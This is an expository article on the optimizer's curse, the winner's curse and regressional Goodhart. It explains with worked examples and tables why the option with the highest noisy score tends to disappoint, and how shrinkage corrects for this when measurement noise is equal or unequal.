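# Regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse: why the option with the highest noisy score disappoints

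## What happens when the option with the highest noisy score is chosen

When someone chooses the option with the highest imperfect score, that score is, on average, higher than the option's real worth, even if nobody has inflated any of the scores. This effect, the optimizer's curse, occurs when a company picks an investment, when scientists report the strongest of many results, and when software keeps the best-rated of several answers from an AI model. Several fields discovered it separately and gave it different names: regression to the mean in statistics, the winner's curse in economics, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, and regressional Goodhart in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The names differ slightly in meaning, but the underlying arithmetic is the same.

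### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) illustrates the effect with three alternatives that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst who does not know this estimates the value of each. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of one and an average of zero, so no estimate is biased high or low. The decision maker then chooses the alternative with the highest estimate.

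Over many repetitions, that highest estimate averages 0.85. The alternative is still worth zero, so all of the 0.85 is error. If the analyst's estimates were typically off by $1 million, the decision maker would on average be counting on $850,000 that does not exist. The average error also grows as the analyst adds alternatives, reaching 1.54 with ten. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) compares this to a student quoting only the best of several exam grades, which gives too flattering a picture even though every examiner marked fairly.

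A smaller example from the same paper by Smith and Winkler shows where the error comes from. Two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. Four outcomes are equally likely: both estimates are high, only the first is, only the second is, or both are low. Picking the higher estimate therefore gives an overestimate in three cases out of four and an underestimate in one. On average, the picked estimate is too high by half the fixed amount, although the average error of each estimate is zero.

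This depends on the two errors being at least partly separate. If they always move together, the only possible outcomes are both high and both low, and the average error of the pick is zero. Real errors are often partly shared. A company comparing several plans for one oil field will probably use the same guess about the amount of oil for all of them, and a mistake in that guess raises or lowers every plan's score without favouring any plan.

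The *true value* of an option, V, is what it is worth to the person choosing. Smith and Winkler think of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A consulting study might provide an estimate for $50,000, while the exact answer would cost millions. True value can differ from the eventual outcome, because a sound investment can still lose money through bad luck. The *proxy score*, U, is the measured or estimated value the chooser uses to rank the options. The *error*, X, is the proxy score minus the true value, so U = V + X. *Selection* here means choosing by proxy score, and the *overestimate* is the expected error of the chosen option.

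An estimate is *unbiased* if its error averages zero for any given true value. This applies to each option's estimate before the options are ranked. An option is more likely to rank highest when its estimate is too high, so the errors of the chosen options no longer average zero. Someone who uses only unbiased estimates can therefore still get less, on average over many decisions, than they estimated. Smith and Winkler proved that with unbiased estimates the average overestimate for the chosen option is never negative, whatever the true values and the distribution of the errors.

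If the analyst measures the winner again independently, the new error averages zero because it played no part in the selection, so the second score equals the true value on average. In the example with three worthless options, the average score falls from 0.85 to zero. People first noticed the effect as this kind of drop between measurements.

### How separate fields found it

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of parents with those of their grown children. When parents were unusually tall or short, their children were on average closer to ordinary height, about two-thirds as far from the average as the parents. He had earlier seen the same pattern in the sizes of seeds. Galton thought this happened because a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and their contribution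 dilutes that of the parents. Later statisticians kept the word "regression" but did not require a biological cause. If one measurement predicts another imperfectly, cases chosen for an extreme first measurement will tend to be less extreme on the second.

The oil industry came to the idea by losing money. In the early 1960s, the Atlantic Refining Company won nearly every tract it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a better way to bid. Ed Capen, who worked on the problem there, recalled the episode for AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. The work eventually led to a 1971 article by Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", in which the term "winner's curse" first appeared.

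As Thaler retells their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), a tract is worth the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate that worth, and the estimates are right on average, though some are far too high and some far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the tract tends to go to a company whose experts overestimated it. A later theoretical paper, *On Competitive Bidding* (1975), confirmed this in a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than the three engineers had argued. In the auction, many parties each have one estimate of the same object, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision maker has estimates of many objects, but in both cases the outcome depends on which estimate is highest.

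Economists have never quite agreed on what "winner's curse" means. Thaler allows two meanings. Either the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money, or the winner makes less than the experts forecast and is only disappointed. Kagel and Levin, in their encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse*, want to reserve the term for bidders who fail to allow for the effect and suffer for it. They complain that many theorists apply it to the gap between the naive estimate and the realistic one, which exists even for a bidder who has allowed for it perfectly. That gap is closely related to the overestimate defined above.

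In corporate finance, K. C. Brown published a short note in 1974 on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. Firms adopt projects with high estimates and drop those with low ones, so the estimates for adopted projects look overoptimistic in hindsight even if the forecasts were unbiased across all the projects considered. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and James March called the difference between a decision's actual and expected results "postdecision surprise." *The Optimizer's Curse* cites both works. It treats negative surprise as disappointment and shows that people who choose by estimated value should expect it.

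By then the point was over thirty years old in the oil business, yet Smith and Winkler judged that decision analysts and management scientists did not understand or appreciate it well. They also suspected that it helped to explain why some executives doubt the final estimate in a careful analysis even when they find no fault in the work. In a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", that found the same bias in decision trees. The three did not know of Smith and Winkler's work when they wrote it. If an analyst picks the better-looking of two options at each branch, and then averages the estimates for those options to value the whole tree, the total comes out too high.

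*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) introduced the idea to readers interested in AI safety, quoting a passage on the effect from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The field's current name for it, regressional Goodhart, comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017). The name refers to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. Garrabrant split the law into at least four mechanisms. In the regressional one, selecting on a proxy selects for the true goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant counts regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as cases of it.

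This version is slightly more general than Smith and Winkler's, because the proxy need not be an estimate of the goal. Height is a proxy for basketball skill, and although we can't subtract skill from height to get an error, we can still compare ranks. A typical member of the tallest one percent plays worse than a typical member of the most skilled one percent, and the tallest person is usually not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model the simple case with a metric equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise and a regulator who admits only cases above some cut-off. They call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects and say it is unavoidable, since any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the extremes.

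Garrabrant's other three kinds need something more than noise, as the basketball example shows. Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy instead of choosing among existing cases. For example, a person might notice that good players are tall and take up basketball in order to grow, wrongly thinking that the sport makes people taller. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled on a court. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, such as an aspiring professional who lies about their height. Regressional Goodhart requires none of these conditions. It occurs even with honest players, ordinary heights and a stable correlation, which is part of the reason Garrabrant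 considers it the mildest of the four.

### Disappointment and wrong choices

When an overestimated option wins, the chooser may expect too much of it, or may have passed over a better one. People often confuse these problems, but the first can occur without the second. In the example with three worthless options, the overestimate is large but the choice does no harm, because all three options are worth the same.

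Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the 2006 paper, give figures for both as the options grow more different. The set-up is the same as before, except that the true values now lie a fixed distance apart, with one below zero, one at zero and one above it.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
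| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

(Distances and overestimates are in standard deviations of the error. The 2006 paper printed smaller overestimates for every distance between zero and three, such as 0.22 where the correct figure is 0.54, because of a mistake in its simulation.)

Wrong choices do the most harm in the rows between the top and bottom. The chance of a "correct" choice is only one in three in the top row, but a mistake there loses nothing, while a mistake in the bottom row would lose a lot but almost never happens. At a distance of 1.0, the chooser misses the best option 27 percent of the time and loses either 1 or 2 units each time, so the average loss is between 0.27 and 0.54. It is closer to 0.27 because it takes a larger error to give the worst option the highest score than to give it to the middle one.

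Even so, the option with the highest score is the best bet in this example, because all three estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand. Garrabrant makes the same point about regressional Goodhart in general. The top proxy score is too high, but the option that has it is still better in expectation than those below. Gelman likewise attributes the curse to the naive forecast, not the decision. On this view, someone can ignore the effect if they only want to choose well, but not if they have to draw up a budget.

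When some scores are noisier than others, a poorly measured option can rank first because of its noise, ahead of a better, more carefully measured one. A chooser who accounted for the difference in precision would have picked differently.

A company whose projects earn less than forecast has not necessarily chosen badly. Choosing the projects with the highest forecasts may have caused the shortfall, but so may forecasters who were too optimistic about every project, including those the company rejected. The company can measure the shortfall, but finding out whether it chose the wrong projects is harder, because it never built the others.

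## How large the overestimate is when all options are measured equally well

A company can calculate how large a shortfall to expect from selection alone before it blames its forecasters. The size depends on how many options it compared, how much their true values differ and how noisy the scores are. If all the scores are equally noisy, a short formula gives the expected shortfall.

### Why the highest of several fair estimates is biased

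Smith and Winkler's result that the average overestimate is never negative has a short proof, which Ben-Haim sets out. Call the truly best option b and the chosen option c. The chosen option has the highest score, so U_c ≥ U_b. The best option has the highest true value, so V_b ≥ V_c. Together these give

U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The left side is the error of the chosen option, and the right side is the error of the truly best option. The scores don't affect which option is truly best, so the best option's error averages zero, as it would for any option named in advance. The chosen option's error is always at least as large, so its average is at least zero. That average is above zero if the scores ever rank a worse option above the best one. This holds even if the errors are not independent.

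If n options are equally good and have independent errors, and F(u) is the chance that a single score falls below u, then the chance that all n scores do is F(u)^n. A score at a given percentile is therefore n·F^(n−1) times as common among winning scores as among scores in general. With three options, a score at the 95th percentile is 2.7 times as common among winners, and a score at the 10th percentile is 0.03 times as common. The two frequencies are equal at about the 58th percentile. Winning scores therefore come mostly from the upper part of the distribution, and with normal errors the average overestimate is 0.85, as in the earlier example.

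### The expected true value behind a score

Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst possible case in one sense, because nobody could tell the options apart even with perfect estimates. Usually the options do differ, and a high score then partly reflects a high true value. The standard way to find how much is to assume that true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ_V, and that errors are independent of them and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ_X. The scores then have variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X². The share of this variance that comes from true differences is the *reliability ratio*, r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

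An option with score u has an expected true value of

E[V | U = u] = m + r(u − m).

The best straight-line prediction of V from U has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of U. Because the error is unrelated to the true value, the covariance of V with V + X is the variance of V, so the slope is r. With normal distributions, the average true value at each score lies exactly on this line. If r is 0.8, an option that scores 100 points above average has an expected value 80 points above average, and the other 20 points are expected error. r is 1 when measurement is perfect and 0 when all the options are equally good, in which case a high score carries no information about value.

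Galton's data on the heights of 205 couples and their 928 grown children follow a line of this kind. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height in this population was 68¼ inches. The children deviated from that average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents, so couples with a mid-parent height of 71¼ inches, three inches above average, would have children averaging 70¼ inches. This prediction is calculated in the same way as one using a reliability ratio, although the two-thirds is not strictly such a ratio, because a parent's height is not a faulty measurement of a child's.

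Galton also found that the parents of a very tall man deviated from the mean only one-third as much as he did, not one and a half times as much, as inverting the regression line would suggest. Galton explained that ordinary couples vastly outnumber exceptional ones, so an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional parents. Similarly, good options outnumber superb ones, so a very high score more often belongs to a good option with a lucky error than to a superb option with an unlucky one.

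This is also why an unbiased estimate can mislead the person who uses it. An estimate is unbiased if the scores of options with the same true value average out to that value. But the person choosing knows only the scores, and so needs the average true value of options with a given score, which is lower than the score when the score is high.

### How high the top score climbs

The *expected maximum*, κ_n, is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For any other normal distribution, the expected maximum of n independent draws is the mean plus κ_n times the standard deviation.

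| Number of options, n | κ_n | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

κ_n has no simple exact formula. The first four rows come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which lists values up to n = 200 computed by numerical integration. The last row uses the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The resulting value agrees with the figure of about 3.2 from a simulation of 5,000 samples in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019).

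The right-hand column is an upper bound, which Nobel (2023) derives in *Gaussian Extreme Values* by averaging exponentials. For any positive s, the exponential of s times the largest draw is one of n such exponentials, one per draw, so it cannot exceed their sum. Each exponential averages exp(s²/2), so the one for the largest draw averages at most n·exp(s²/2). Taking logarithms gives κ_n ≤ (ln n)/s + s/2. The right side is smallest when s = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The draws need not be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent.

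People often use √(2 ln n) as an estimate of κ_n as well as a bound, but it is a poor estimate. It is three-quarters too high at n = 3, and at n = 50 it gives 2.80 when the true value is 2.25. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it this way unless n is "fantastically large". Even at a billion draws, they find that it gives 6.44 instead of 6.09. Their figures also show that the expected maximum grows slowly, not quite doubling between a thousand options and a billion.

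The chosen option's error can't be larger than the largest error among all n options. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ_X, the average overestimate is therefore at most σ_X·√(2 ln n), regardless of how the true values are distributed or whether the errors are correlated. Calculating this limit requires only n and σ_X.

### The real and illusory parts of the lead

The top score exceeds the mean true value by σ_U·κ_n on average. The regression formula divides this lead in two:

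- real part: r·σ_U·κ_n
- illusory part: (1 − r)·σ_U·κ_n

The real part is how much better the winner actually is than the average option, and the illusory part is the overestimate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same split for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score best.

Hu and Tang point out that animal and plant breeders have long used this equation. A breeder selects parents by a visible trait, such as weight, and uses the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict how much of the parents' advantage will reach the offspring. S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the average, R is the amount by which their offspring do, and h² is the heritability of the trait, which corresponds to r. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, the equation's origin is unclear, though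 Karl Pearson had elements of it in 1903 and Jay Lush popularized it in 1937. Breeders usually keep a group of parents instead of a single winner, so they replace κ_n with the group's average lead. If they keep the top 5 percent, that lead is 2.06 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the offspring would be only about 0.62 standard deviations above average, and 70 percent of the parents' advantage would be lost.

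The chapter also warns that the equation requires a straight-line relation between parents and offspring, a limit that applies outside breeding too. If the relation curves, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages, so the size of the lead no longer determines how much of it is real. Normal distributions guarantee a straight line, but other distributions, such as those with heavy-tailed errors, may not.

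### Thirty charities

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines an evaluator comparing 30 charitable programmes by lives saved per million dollars. The true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and r = 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. Since κ_30 is 2.04, the top score averages about 228. Its true value averages 0.8 of that, or about 183, so the overestimate averages about 46.

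The blogger simulated this ten thousand times and found that the top score was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25 percent more than the true value. The formula explains the percentage. The ratio of the illusory part to the real part is (1 − r)/r, which here is 0.2/0.8. The number of options cancels out, so with a mean of zero the expected top score would be 25 percent above the expected true value for three programmes or three thousand. In lives, though, both parts grow:

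| Programmes compared | Average top score | Average true value of the pick | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 76 | 19 |
| 10 | 172 | 138 | 34 |
| 30 | 228 | 183 | 46 |
| 100 | 280 | 224 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 362 | 290 | 72 |

(Rounding accounts for small mismatches between columns.)

Only about 22 of the 46 lives are lost by sometimes choosing the wrong programme. The best of 30 programmes is worth 204 lives on average (100 × 2.04), and an evaluator with perfect information would pick it, while the noisy evaluator gets 183. The remaining 24 is the amount by which the top score exceeds the best programme's true value, so no choice could have delivered it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on correcting the results of randomized experiments, notes that some researchers define the winner's curse by comparing the top estimate with the truly best option, while others compare it with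 the option they selected. In this example the curse is 24 lives under the first definition and 46 under the second, so two studies of the same decision could report very different figures and both be correct.

More precise measurement reduces the overestimate much more than it improves the choice. If the evaluator halves the errors to 25, r rises to 0.94 and the overestimate drops from 46 to 12, but the true value of the pick rises only from 183 to 198. If the errors double to 100, half of any lead is due to error, on average. The top score then averages 289, while the true value of the chosen programme averages 144.

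### Gaps between the options and errors in common

The overestimate also equals σ_X·κ_n·√(1 − r). When all the options are equally good, r is zero and the overestimate is the full σ_X·κ_n. As the true values differ more, r approaches one and the overestimate shrinks.

In Smith and Winkler's table of three options with fixed gaps, the overestimate also declines as the options spread out, but more steeply. If three true values are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1.0, the formula gives an overestimate of 0.60. With fixed gaps of 1.0, Smith and Winkler's correction gives 0.54. With the same errors, raising both the standard deviation of the true values and the fixed gap to 2.0 gives overestimates of 0.38 and 0.21, and raising them to 3.0 gives 0.27 and 0.07. Random values, unlike evenly spaced ones, are sometimes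 nearly tied however widely they are spread on average, and in a near tie the errors decide the winner. The random version is probably the better guide for most real decisions, since options such as investment projects are rarely evenly spaced in value.

The faulty figures in the 2006 paper made the overestimate appear to shrink much faster than it does as the gap grows. At a gap of only 0.2, the paper gave an overestimate of 0.66 instead of 0.84. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, but Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old numbers.

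The overestimate is also smaller when the options share part of their error, because the shared part favours no option over another. Hu and Tang's model splits each error into a part common to all the candidates and a part specific to each, and only the specific part goes into the formula. Suppose that in the charity example half of the error variance is common, perhaps because the evaluator used the same figure for the cost of staff in every programme. The overestimate falls from 46 lives to 24, and the true value of the pick rises from 183 to 193. An evaluator who assumed independent errors would then correct too much, as titotal warns. The common error still makes all the scores in any one comparison too high or too low, typically by about 35 lives, and it averages out only over many comparisons, each with a new common error.

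Negatively correlated errors make the overestimate larger. In Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, the overestimate was half the fixed error. If the two errors always have opposite signs, one estimate is always too high and the chooser always picks it, so the overestimate is the full error. This could happen when an analyst must divide a known total between two options, because any amount wrongly credited to one is taken from the other.

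### Why the posterior mean has no such bias

The regression formula can also correct the scores. The *prior* is the distribution of true values assumed before measuring anything, and the *posterior mean* is the expected true value given the scores. In the normal model with a known prior, the posterior mean is m + r(u − m). Replacing each score with its posterior mean is a form of *shrinkage*, since it pulls every score toward the average. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior means and call the method "disciplined skepticism".

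A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted figures are also estimates, so picking the highest one should produce the curse again.

If the prior is right, picking the programme with the highest expected true value given all 30 scores does not lead to an overestimate on average. The scores already determine which programme that is, so picking it adds no information and leaves its expected true value unchanged. The average error is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so zero overall. This argument doesn't apply to the raw scores, because they are not expected true values given the data. When titotal multiplied each score by 0.8 and ran the simulation again, the figure for the top programme was too high about as often as it was too low.

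Statisticians have found this result odd. In 1994 Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior distribution is the same whether someone chose a quantity in advance or picked it because of the data, and *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) discusses this "selection paradox" for experiments that compare several treatments. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) retells an example by Stephen Senn in which a company tests drug compounds whose true effects have a prior mean of zero and a variance of one, with an error variance of four. The expected true effect of the best-looking compound is one-fifth of its measured effect, whether the company tested two compounds or two hundred. Testing more compounds tends to raise the top score, and the expected overestimate is four-fifths of that score, so the overestimate grows with the number tested while the fraction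 stays the same. The correction therefore needs no separate adjustment for the number of compounds.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that selection needs no separate correction if each true value and its data arise together. Suppose that many laboratories each test a different drug once, and a journal prints only the positive results. A reader who knows the prior for such drugs can apply the usual formula to a printed result. But if one laboratory tests a single drug repeatedly until a trial comes out positive, and publishes only that trial, the usual formula gives too high an answer, because even a useless drug would eventually produce a positive trial. Someone who sees the scores of all the options is not in this second situation.

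The prior also has to be right. An evaluator who thinks the programmes' true values have a standard deviation of 200, when it is really 100, will multiply the scores by 0.94 instead of 0.8 and still expect 32 lives too many from the top programme. If the evaluator assumes 50, the forecast will be about 69 lives too low. As the assumed spread grows without limit, the multiplier approaches one and the posterior mean becomes the raw score. Taking scores at face value therefore amounts to assuming that true values of any size are equally likely, which is rarely sensible for charities or drugs. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports a similar point from Dawid, that if an ordinary estimate is unreasonable after selection, so is any prior that leads to much the same answer.

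### Why the top scorer is still the best pick

If all the scores are equally noisy and the options share one prior, the correction uses the same m and r for every option. It moves the scores closer together but leaves their order unchanged, so the option with the highest score also has the highest expected true value. In titotal's simulation, the top-scoring programme was truly the best slightly more than half the time, and otherwise was usually among the best three. *Valuing Winners* accordingly predicts that uncorrected estimates will do well when the only aim is to choose the best treatment. The correction still changes the forecast, which can affect whether to fund any programme at all if the money has another use. If the million dollars could save 200 lives elsewhere, a top score of 228 would favour funding the programme, but its expected true value is only 183, so the money would be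 better spent elsewhere.

Comparing more options also remains worthwhile, because the true value of the pick grows along with the overestimate. Going from 30 programmes to 100 raises the expected overestimate by 10 lives and the expected true value of the pick by 42. Measuring the original 30 perfectly would raise the expected true value by less, from 183 to 204.

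## When unequal measurement error makes the top score the wrong choice

The option with the highest score has the highest expected true value only when all the scores are equally noisy. If some scores are much noisier than others, the top score usually comes from the noisy group, and picking that option can be worse than picking at random.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when a powerful optimizer works from an imperfect measure. The entry *Goodhart's Curse* in the online encyclopedia Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100.

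The highest score among the five good actions averages about $12. A bad action beats that if its error exceeds about $32, only a third of a standard deviation, so each bad action has a 37 percent chance of beating it. The chance that all five bad actions fall short is 0.63⁵, or about 10 percent, so a bad action gets the top score about 90 percent of the time. On average, the top score is about $99, but the chosen action loses about $17. Picking an action at random would lose only $5 on average.

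### Grounded and speculative programmes

The bad actions in that example are worse as well as noisier, but a difference in noise alone can make the top score the wrong choice. In a second simulation, titotal kept the 30 charitable programmes and the spread of their true values but made half of them "speculative", with errors of 200 lives instead of 50. The speculative programmes were as good on average as the other 15, which titotal calls "grounded". Over ten thousand runs, a speculative programme had the highest raw score 93 percent of the time. In about 70 percent of runs, the evaluator would have done better to choose the top scorer of the other type.

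The regression formula explains this, because the reliability ratio is still 0.8 for the grounded programmes but only 0.2 for the speculative ones. On average, the best-looking of 15 grounded programmes scores 194 and has a true value of 155. The best-looking of 15 speculative programmes scores 388 but has a true value of 78, half that of the grounded winner despite twice the score. In general, the top score in a group averages σ_V·κ_n/√r above the mean, and that option's true value averages σ_V·κ_n·√r above the mean. Extra noise therefore raises the winner's apparent lead and cuts its real lead by the same factor.

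The settings of the simulation imply these averages for four ways of choosing:

| Way of choosing | Average true value of the pick (lives) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring speculative programme | 78 |
| Highest raw score among all 30 | 89 |
| Highest-scoring grounded programme | 155 |
| Highest score after multiplying by 0.8 or 0.2 | 157 |

An evaluator who ranks programmes by raw score would save many more lives by ignoring the speculative half of the list. Weighting the scores shifts the preference from speculative programmes to grounded ones. With weighting, titotal found that a grounded programme won 90 percent of the time and that the choice between the two types was right in 75 percent of runs. But weighting saves only two more lives than ignoring the speculative programmes, because evaluations this noisy seldom reveal a speculative programme good enough to displace the best grounded one.

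### When to change the order

Suppose two options, A and B, come from groups with the same mean true value, m. A has the higher expected value if

r_A(u_A − m) > r_B(u_B − m).

In titotal's simulation the mean m is zero, so a speculative programme has to score four times as high as a grounded one to have the same expected true value. If the groups have different means, each option needs its own m, and A has the higher expected true value when m_A + r_A(u_A − m_A) is greater than m_B + r_B(u_B − m_B).

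r depends on how large the errors are relative to the spread of true values, not on the size of the errors alone. As titotal points out, if one group has errors twice as large but its true values are also twice as spread out, both groups should get the same weight. A precise estimate also doesn't make an option good, since a donor can be almost certain that buying an Xbox saves no lives.

The correction also raises the estimates for noisy options that score below average. A speculative programme that scores −200 has an expected value of −40, while a grounded one with the same score has an expected value of −160. Noise makes both high and low scores less reliable, so a general penalty for uncertainty would be a mistake.

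### When a higher score predicts a lower value

An evaluator may not know which options have noisy scores. A very high score for an option is then evidence that its score is noisy, since most very high scores come from the noisy group. If that evidence is strong enough, an option with a higher score can have a lower expected value.

The table below applies this to a pool like titotal's, where half the options are grounded and half are speculative, for someone who sees an option's score but not its type. Grounded errors stay at 50, and the size of the speculative errors varies by column.

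| Score | Expected value, speculative errors of 150 | Errors of 200 | Errors of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 56 | 62 |
| 200 | 99 | 85 | 84 |
| 300 | 114 | 81 | 41 |
| 400 | 129 | 84 | 18 |
| 500 | 155 | 100 | 19 |

With errors of 150, expected value always rises with the score. With errors of 200, it dips slightly in the middle of the range. With errors of 500, a programme that scores 400 is worth less than a quarter as much, on average, as one that scores 200. Beyond the dip, expected value rises again, because almost every option at those scores is speculative, and within that group a higher score is still better.

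By the regression formula, options with score u have an expected value of m + ρ(u)(u − m), where m is the mean and ρ(u) is the average reliability ratio at that score. Expected value falls as the score rises wherever a 1 percent larger lead over the mean comes with a drop of more than 1 percent in average reliability. Such a reversal requires reliability to vary a lot between options, so unequal noise alone is not enough.

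In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed that this happens to top performers in real competitions. In their model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, as when a song gets airplay because it is already popular. This feedback amplifies luck, and its strength varies. An extreme result suggests strong feedback more than great merit, so the "second best" performers have the highest expected merit. In *A normative theory of luck* (2023), Liu and Tsay trace this reversal to the assumption that merit varies less between performers than feedback strength does.

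Liu and Tsay illustrate this with an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single's average rank was between 40 and 45 at best. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single, and Liu and Tsay suggest that record labels should try to sign these acts. The pattern fits the model, but chart positions test it only indirectly, since the next single's rank also depends on luck and feedback.

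Liu and Tsay also ran what they call an exploratory survey, asking academics about the impact of published papers. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could receive fewer votes for impact. This reversal occurred in the middle of the citation range, not at the top, much like the dip in the table's column for errors of 200.

A reversal can also occur when every option's error comes from the same distribution, if that distribution produces enough extreme values. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high skill (1) or low skill (0) and a fixed amount of luck. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10 percent. With normally distributed luck, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. With luck from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very long tails,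 the share rose at first, then fell back toward its initial 50 percent.

Two-thirds of firms with Cauchy luck that perform above 1 are highly skilled, but only 53 percent of those that perform above 10 are. A skill advantage of 1 hardly matters at the higher threshold, because a highly skilled firm needs luck above 9 and a less skilled firm needs luck above 10, which are almost equally likely. Denrell and colleagues proved that the highly skilled share approaches one half as the threshold rises if and only if the distribution of luck is "long-tailed", meaning that a draw above a very large number will almost certainly exceed that number plus any fixed amount. The normal distribution does not have this property.

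Normal errors whose variance differs at random from option to option can produce a Cauchy distribution, so unequal normal errors and equal long-tailed errors may be the same thing to someone who can't tell which options have the large variances. Fresh measurement helps here too. When Denrell and colleagues gave each firm new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the Cauchy distribution, because a firm had to pass many separate tests.

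### Whether to search more widely

Adding options always raises the expected value of the pick when scores are equally noisy, but when the noise is unequal, the effect depends on which options one adds. An evaluator who picks the top scorer from 15 grounded programmes gets 155 lives on average. Adding 15 more grounded programmes raises that to 183. Adding 15 speculative ones instead lowers it to 89 if the evaluator ranks by raw score, but raises it to 157 if they weight scores correctly. An evaluator who weights scores correctly never loses by considering more options, since they can disregard the additions.

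AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (turntrout) describes a raffle in which adding options lowers the average value of the prize the winner takes. The winner may choose one prize. One is a book worth 10, which the winner can judge with an error of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, which the winner judges with an error of 4. With 10 widgets, the winner takes a widget 13 percent of the time, and the average prize is worth 8.8. With 100, the winner takes a widget 68 percent of the time, and the average falls to 3.8. With 1,000, the winner almost always takes a widget.

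In 1991, the organization theorist James March described the extreme case for competing firms. In Liu and Tsay's summary of his model, as the number of competitors approaches infinity, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the most variable performance, whatever its average.

Wider searches often bring in poorly measured options, because people know most about the things they have already tried. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a decision maker fits a standard regression model to past treatments and picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The model can be accurate on average across the past data even when none of the chosen treatment's predicted benefit is real. The error here comes from a model of the wrong form rather than from random noise, but picking the best prediction still favours options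 that the model overestimates. The paper argues that ordinary regression behaves similarly when there are many variables and the data are sparse in places.

According to Arbital, searching a large set of options is safe if the chooser has a good prior and knows how noisy each estimate is, if the estimates are very precise, if the errors are mostly shared between options, or if the best options are ahead by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Turner's book is 9 points ahead of the widgets, which is plenty against one widget but not against 1,000, because the largest of 1,000 widget errors averages about 13 points.

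### Choosing without knowing which scores are noisy

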